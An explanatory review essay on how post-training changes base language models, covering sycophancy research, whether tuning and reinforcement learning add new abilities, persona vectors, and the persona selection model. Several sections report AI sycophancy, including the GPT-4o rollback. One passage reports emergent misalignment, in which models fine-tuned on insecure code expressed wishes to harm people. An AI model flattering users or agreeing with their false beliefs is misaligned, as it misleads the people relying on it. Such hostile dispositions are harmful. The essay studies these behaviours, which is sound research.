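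Another measure, MAUVE, compares two collections of text and gives a score of 1 if they are indistinguishable. On Reddit, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 and their tuned versions 0.41 to 0.90.

The tuned models also revealed too much at once. In a travel-planning task, each simulated user had a list of preferences to discuss with an assistant. People expressed an average of 0.9 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 2.8 to 6.6 for tuned models. When the assistant first asked how the user was, the person and the base model said they were well, while the tuned model added that it wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

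Base models were not better on every test. In conversations about bookings, researchers labelled each message by its purpose, such as giving information or thanking someone. The order of these purposes was slightly closer to people's in tuned Qwen2.5 models than in their base models. Base models can also wander off topic or lose track of what the speaker wants in a long conversation. Both kinds of model have difficulty imitating someone with less knowledge than they have, such as a student with a typical misconception.

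A tandem model is meant to keep a base model on topic. The base model writes several possible messages, and a tuned model picks one without changing it. In the booking conversations, this gave the most human-like sequences of messages. It also raised the MAUVE score from 0.67 to 0.87 with Mistral's 24-billion-parameter base model, but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.40 with Qwen3 14B's base model. On Reddit, the tandem models' replies were somewhat less varied than those of the base models alone. These results don't support the paper's claim that tandem models are the most accurate and diverse overall.

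### Agreeing with the user

The tandem paper lists sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) as a problem that post-training causes and base models do not have. Earlier results are less clear. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography that hinted at a user's opinion, and then a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Larger models agreed with the user more often. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so over 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language-processing research.

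Models were about equally sycophantic regardless of how much RLHF they had received, including those that had received none. Perez and colleagues suggested that base models learn to agree from online discussions between like-minded people. If a base model's probabilities are forecasts, its agreement is a prediction that agreement comes next in this kind of conversation.

That prediction depends on the training text and the prompt. In a 2023 rerun of the language-processing questions on OpenAI's models, the base model davinci agreed with the user only about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean the user's view had no effect. OpenAI's larger base models were no more sycophantic than its smaller ones. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic, and text-davinci-001 was much less so than text-davinci-002.

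*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when preference training makes a model more likely to agree with a false belief. With light training, this happens if the reward model gives responses that agree with the belief a higher average score than responses that correct it. With heavier training, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can have the same effect, even if agreeing responses score lower on average.

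A model that already rejects a false claim firmly is harder to push into agreement. Suppose the reward model scores agreement just 0.02 higher than correction. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the formula for π* multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.72. A model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time would then agree 40% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would agree only 2.7% of the time.

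Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction when a user is wrong. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model used for comparison.

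One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not train a model with it. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only implies a belief.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, because people may favour answers that match their own mistakes. They did not test this, but it fits users' complaints that ChatGPT flattered them after OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had trained the model too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other reward signals that had limited sycophancy.

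Before the release, OpenAI had not told its testers to look for sycophancy. Some said the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in trials. A few days later, the company restored an earlier version. Willison (2025), who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", welcomed a longer one that described how the company builds and tests its updates.

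## Did the training teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI suggested that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. It reasoned that the training could teach the model little new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

The 2% figure is weak support for the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the 60 petaflop/s-days that Ouyang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning would be enough to pretrain a 2.9-billion-parameter model on all of GPT-3's training text. Such a model can learn a great deal. Reinforcement learning teaches much less for the same compute because each response receives only a single score, but we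 can't infer that from the percentage alone.

The small amount of new text is a better argument that the training brought out existing abilities. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, while the labellers' responses to customers' prompts had a median length of 39 tokens. So little text severely limits how many new facts the training could have taught. The model's behaviour could still change a lot, because a habit that scores well can spread to every response. The model could also have learned a new ability that takes little text to explain, just as someone who knows how the chess pieces move can learn castling from a few sentences.

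A better test is to look for the ability in the base model. If the ability was already there, a good prompt or very light training should bring it out. It might also turn up occasionally when the base model makes many attempts. Researchers have also looked for traces of it in the base model's internal workings.

### Following instructions after very little training

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues created LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs, without reinforcement learning. For 43% of test prompts, people judged LIMA's responses at least as good as GPT-4's. The researchers proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style to use with users.

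The 43% figure for LIMA includes ties, so people still preferred GPT-4's response to most prompts. But a thousand training examples can't have taught LIMA most of what it wrote about.

Lin and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They had a tuned model write a response, then gave the base model the same text up to each token and checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. With Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked that token first more than three-quarters of the time. Where the two models differed, the tuned model's token was often stylistic, such as part of a transition or a disclaimer.

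This method makes the change look smaller than it is, because at every position the base model is given the tokens the tuned model has already chosen. Suppose the two models agree completely on 92 tokens of a 100-token response, and the base model gives each of the other eight a probability of 2%. The chance of the base model writing the whole response by itself is 0.02 to the eighth power, or about one in 40 trillion. A few tokens near the start can decide whether the text is an answer or another question.

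Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour without training. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three fixed sample exchanges before the user's request. On their own test set, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat some tuned versions. Zhao and colleagues found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) that URIAL still trailed instruction tuning on established tests of chat quality. Adding more good examples to the prompt helped but did not close the gap.

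In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned base models on responses alone, without the accompanying instructions. The models still answered requests, and they won roughly 43% of head-to-head comparisons against models trained on both instructions and responses, where 50% would be a tie. The researchers also got a base model to follow instructions by adjusting its probabilities with three handwritten rules: gradually raise the chance of ending the text, penalise repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words.

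A model can't learn how requests relate to answers from data that contains no requests, so these base models must have learned it in pretraining. The FLAN experiments of 2021 seem to conflict with this, since models trained without instructions did substantially worse on unseen types of task. Those tasks often had a fixed set of answers, which may partly explain the different results. Hewitt and colleagues also used newer base models, whose pretraining data may have contained more instructions.

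The claim that fine-tuning changes only style is weakest for difficult tasks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that scores on mathematics and other reasoning tasks kept rising as researchers added fine-tuning examples. Developers also behave as if more data helps. Olmo 3 Instruct's supervised fine-tuning used 2.15 million prompts, over 2,000 times as many as LIMA's.

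### Do tuned models fail where their base models fail?

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych compared instruction-tuned models given only an instruction with base models given worked examples. They did the instruction tuning themselves, so they knew which tasks each tuned model had been trained on. They used 37 of the FLAN datasets to tune Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

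Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between base and tuned models' performance: tasks that were easy for the base model tended to be easy for the tuned one. On six tasks unlike anything in the tuning data, the tuned models could not solve any that the base models failed even when given examples. Both kinds of model did worse when the researchers replaced informative labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2", or translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic. They conclude that pretraining data limits what tuned models can do, much as it limits base models.

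The correlation can't establish such a limit because it is Spearman's correlation, which compares only how two models rank the tasks. If instruction tuning added 20 points to every score, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. Some tasks are also harder than others for any model of this size.

The six unfamiliar tasks are more relevant, but they are few, and scores on them were generally close to guessing. The tuned Llama 2 model did best on tasks it had practised, less well on related tasks and worst on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if the tuning taught skills that carried over only to similar tasks. The study also did not include reinforcement learning, where the debate about new abilities has since been most intense.

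### Does reinforcement learning extend reasoning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on tasks with checkable answers. It has greatly improved their scores in mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the trained models could solve problems that their starting models could not.

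They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here is an invented example with two problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 30% | 90% |
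| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average solved in one attempt (pass@1) | 16% | 45% |
| Average solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) | 99.7% | 50% |

The training nearly triples the score on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. The base models had to produce readable answers without any worked examples.

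A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On the AIME, it did so for five of the six problems that they could judge clearly. They also tested the models on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

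"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. By contrast, the paper found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, could add new ways of reasoning.

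*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that would produce such a limit. Many RLVR methods score each response against its group's average, so a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. With eight attempts per group and a success rate of one in 1,000, all of them fail more than 99% of the time, so the model seldom learns from the problems it would learn most from.

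To get around this, Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve. They fine-tuned the model on those solutions before reinforcement learning, and repeated the process for three rounds. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The result shows how much a few well-chosen examples can add, which is another reason to doubt inferences from the small size of a training set. Since the method includes some distillation, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

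*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes that this limit exists. Total pass@256 can fall even when some problems become solvable, because the model stops solving others. The paper follows problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and reports that ordinary RLVR made some of them solvable, including on a benchmark outside the training data.

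Chance could account for part of that. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It then has a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256 attempts, even if it has learned nothing. Chance is a harder explanation to support for another result in the paper, where training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised total pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's.

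*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also treats the losses as a fault that developers can reduce. It reports that most of its training method's advantage came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could occasionally solve. That ability matters in practice when a program can make many attempts and pick out the right one.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can create complex skills by improving simple steps that the base model already performs. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will get all 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts, so it has less than a 1% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. The base model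 could already perform each step, but its users would almost never have seen it solve the whole problem.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even randomly chosen tokens would produce a correct proof. Saying that the base model could already do something therefore means little without a limit on the number of attempts. The study's limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts are reasonable for testing what more sampling could achieve, but they are far more than a chat user would try.

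The evidence from late 2026 is still divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changed which outputs a model favoured but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test in which a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. Its trained version solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had missed, so the developers cancelled a longer training run. They call the finding decisive only for their own system, and they did not test recipes designed for prolonged training.

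*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable on problems the base model already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of the base model's ability.

Most of these experiments used fairly small models and short training runs. OpenAI's 2% figure also no longer describes all post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) notes that some laboratories now use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Even if the limit holds for the models Yue and colleagues tested, it may not hold with that much reinforcement learning.

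### What carries over inside the network

Researchers can also compare the internal workings of models. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A consistent difference between the activations for two kinds of text defines a direction. In a method called steering, researchers add that direction to the activations while the model writes, which can change its output.

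In research described by Anthropic, researchers recorded the activations of three open models while the models wrote as 275 different characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. The characters varied most along a direction that ran from ghosts and hermits at one end to consultants and analysts at the other. This direction closely matched the difference between the models' usual assistant persona and the average of the other characters. The researchers called this difference the Assistant Axis.

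When the researchers extracted the axis from the base versions of some of these models, it looked very similar and was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. The axis therefore existed before post-training, though post-training determines where on it a model normally sits. The tuned models could also still produce other characters. When the researchers steered them away from the assistant end, some invented names and human life stories.

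Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the point in training at which such directions appear. They used Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published copies of the model saved during pretraining. For each of four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), they had the model continue stories about a character with the trait and about one without it. The average activations for the first set minus those for the second gave a "persona vector", v. To steer a model, they changed its activations h at one layer to

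h + c × μ × v/‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer, and c sets the strength.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the vector for humour developed much more slowly than the one for evil. Vectors from these early copies of the model could still steer the finished instruction-tuned model. Their direction changed considerably over the rest of pretraining. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 means the same direction, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

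Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates these personas and post-training only adjusts how strongly they appear. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because it shows that a direction from early in training still works after post-training but doesn't rule out that post-training added something else.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined which questions a model changes its answer to when a user states an opposing opinion. Across 29 base models and their tuned versions, the patterns before and after tuning were almost unrelated, with a median similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a match. But how much a model gave way overall typically changed by only about 0.11, sometimes up and sometimes down. A base model can thus contain a general direction for sycophancy, while post-training determines when the model is sycophantic.

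### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues combine much of this evidence into an account they call the persona selection model. In pretraining, a language model learns to play many different characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. The researchers credit earlier writers, including janus, with the underlying idea.

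The account predicts that a model will generalise from each training example by making the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained models to write insecure code for ordinary programming requests and the models then also expressed a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

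In the mixture of documents, training on insecure code shifts the odds toward a malicious Assistant much more when the user didn't ask for such code. Suppose a well-meaning Assistant is initially 1,000 times as probable as a malicious one under the model, and the malicious one is 50 times as likely to slip insecure code into an ordinary task. Two training examples of this multiply the odds of malice by 2,500, making the malicious Assistant 2.5 times as probable as the well-meaning one. If the user had asked for insecure code, both would be about equally likely to write it, so the odds would hardly change.

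In the strictest form of this view, fine-tuning only provides new evidence about which character is speaking. Some behaviour of tuned models fits that well. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual chat format, it continued the text as part of a computer file. GPT-3 had done much the same with the moon-landing request.

Other results don't fit the view that training changes only the Assistant's character. In one test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would give it a probability problem if a coin landed heads and ask for help with mass poisoning if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. The model was writing the user's words,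 so a change confined to the Assistant's character should not have affected which result it wrote. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text the model writes, but say that several other explanations are possible.

Marks and colleagues also cite studies in which a small share of internal features, under 1% in one case, appeared only in tuned models. Many of these features concern behaviour specific to chatbots, such as refusing requests. They caution that current methods may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would make a tuned model look more like its base model than it is.

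They leave open how completely the Assistant's character explains a model's behaviour, and whether the model could pursue goals that belong to none of its characters. They also say that the extent to which post-training only brings out existing abilities is poorly understood. One study they cite found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar methods of encryption. Another found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. They expect more post-training to teach more new abilities, but they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers expanded post-training considerably.

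### A difference that showed only after fine-tuning

Most studies of this question take a base model that someone else has pretrained and vary the training that follows. Minder and colleagues varied the pretraining instead. They pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of text. For one version, they added short comments to about 10% of the documents. In these comments, a first-person narrator judges the document's content by a written set of values, the "constitution". They then gave both versions the same supervised fine-tuning on responses that expressed those values.

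The researchers tested the models on dilemmas such as whether an AI should report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Before fine-tuning, the version with the comments favoured the risky option 2.8 percentage points less often than the ordinary version. After fine-tuning, the gap was 18.2 points. On questions about the constitution, the gap grew from 2.8 to 11.5 points.

Since the fine-tuning was identical, the larger gap must come from a difference in pretraining that barely affected the base models' answers. In another test that supports this, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model whose pretraining data included the article still cited it 21% as often as it did after the full fine-tuning, while the ordinary model never cited it.

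This is good evidence that post-training can bring out something learned earlier. It also weakens the common argument that if a base model doesn't show a behaviour, post-training must have taught it.

The sizes of the gaps are less certain. The researchers scored base and tuned models with different prompts, so the growth from 2.8 to 18.2 points may partly reflect the change of test. With a smaller model that had 1.7 billion parameters and less pretraining, the gap in the dilemmas was only 2.2 points even after fine-tuning. The advantage in the dilemmas also largely disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned with ordinary responses to the same prompts instead of responses that matched the comments.

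Minder and colleagues' results don't establish their stronger claim that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, and switching to the value-laden responses also improved the ordinary model's results. They have not yet tested whether the effects of the comments survive reinforcement learning.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

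Much of the evidence that training brought out existing abilities comes from recent base models, whose pretraining data may have included chatbot conversations and instruction data. If such a model answers a request, it may have learned to do so from the outputs of an earlier post-trained model. Marks and colleagues suggest that text about earlier chatbots may also give each generation of models a clearer concept of an AI assistant.

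Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, pretrained models only on instructions and answers. They collected about 18 million queries from sources such as search engines, forums and chatbot logs, and turned them into templates with blanks. A program matched each document in an ordinary pretraining collection to suitable templates, filled in the blanks from the document, and used passages from it as answers. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the document. This produced more than a billion instruction-answer pairs.

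They then compared models with 1.8 billion parameters, pretrained on the same number of tokens of either the original documents or the pairs.

| Collection | Original documents, accuracy on MixEval | Instruction pairs, accuracy on MixEval | How often a judge preferred the second model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens | 17.8% | 31.7% | 73.6% |
| 300 billion tokens | 24.0% | 33.0% | 63.6% |

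(MixEval is a collection of questions from established tests. The judge, another language model, compared responses to a separate set of everyday requests.)

The test prompts used the same "Instruction:" and "Answer:" labels as the instruction pairs, which favoured the second model. Patel and colleagues also expect ordinary pretraining to be better for predicting general text. But their model is hard to classify as either base or instruction-tuned. It was only pretrained, but it answers requests because all its training text consisted of requests and answers. Post-training also contributed, since the researchers used an instruction-tuned Llama model to produce the examples used to train their conversion programs.

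No existing base model is likely to be that extreme, but the problem affects how far newer results apply to GPT-3. The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models that Yue and colleagues tested date from 2024, and may have been trained on many worked solutions before any reinforcement learning. The Assistant Axis was also found in recent models, so its presence in their base versions doesn't show that GPT-3 had one. LIMA's base model and Llama 2 are closer to GPT-3, though both came out in 2023, after ChatGPT.

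The most relevant evidence on GPT-3 itself is older. A better prompt layout alone greatly improved a mid-sized GPT-3 model's translations, so the model already had that ability before any instruction tuning. But labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a good few-shot prompt. Either a better prompt could have brought out more of GPT-3's abilities, or the training had added something that no prompt could supply. Nobody outside OpenAI can now settle this by drawing hundreds of samples from the original davinci.
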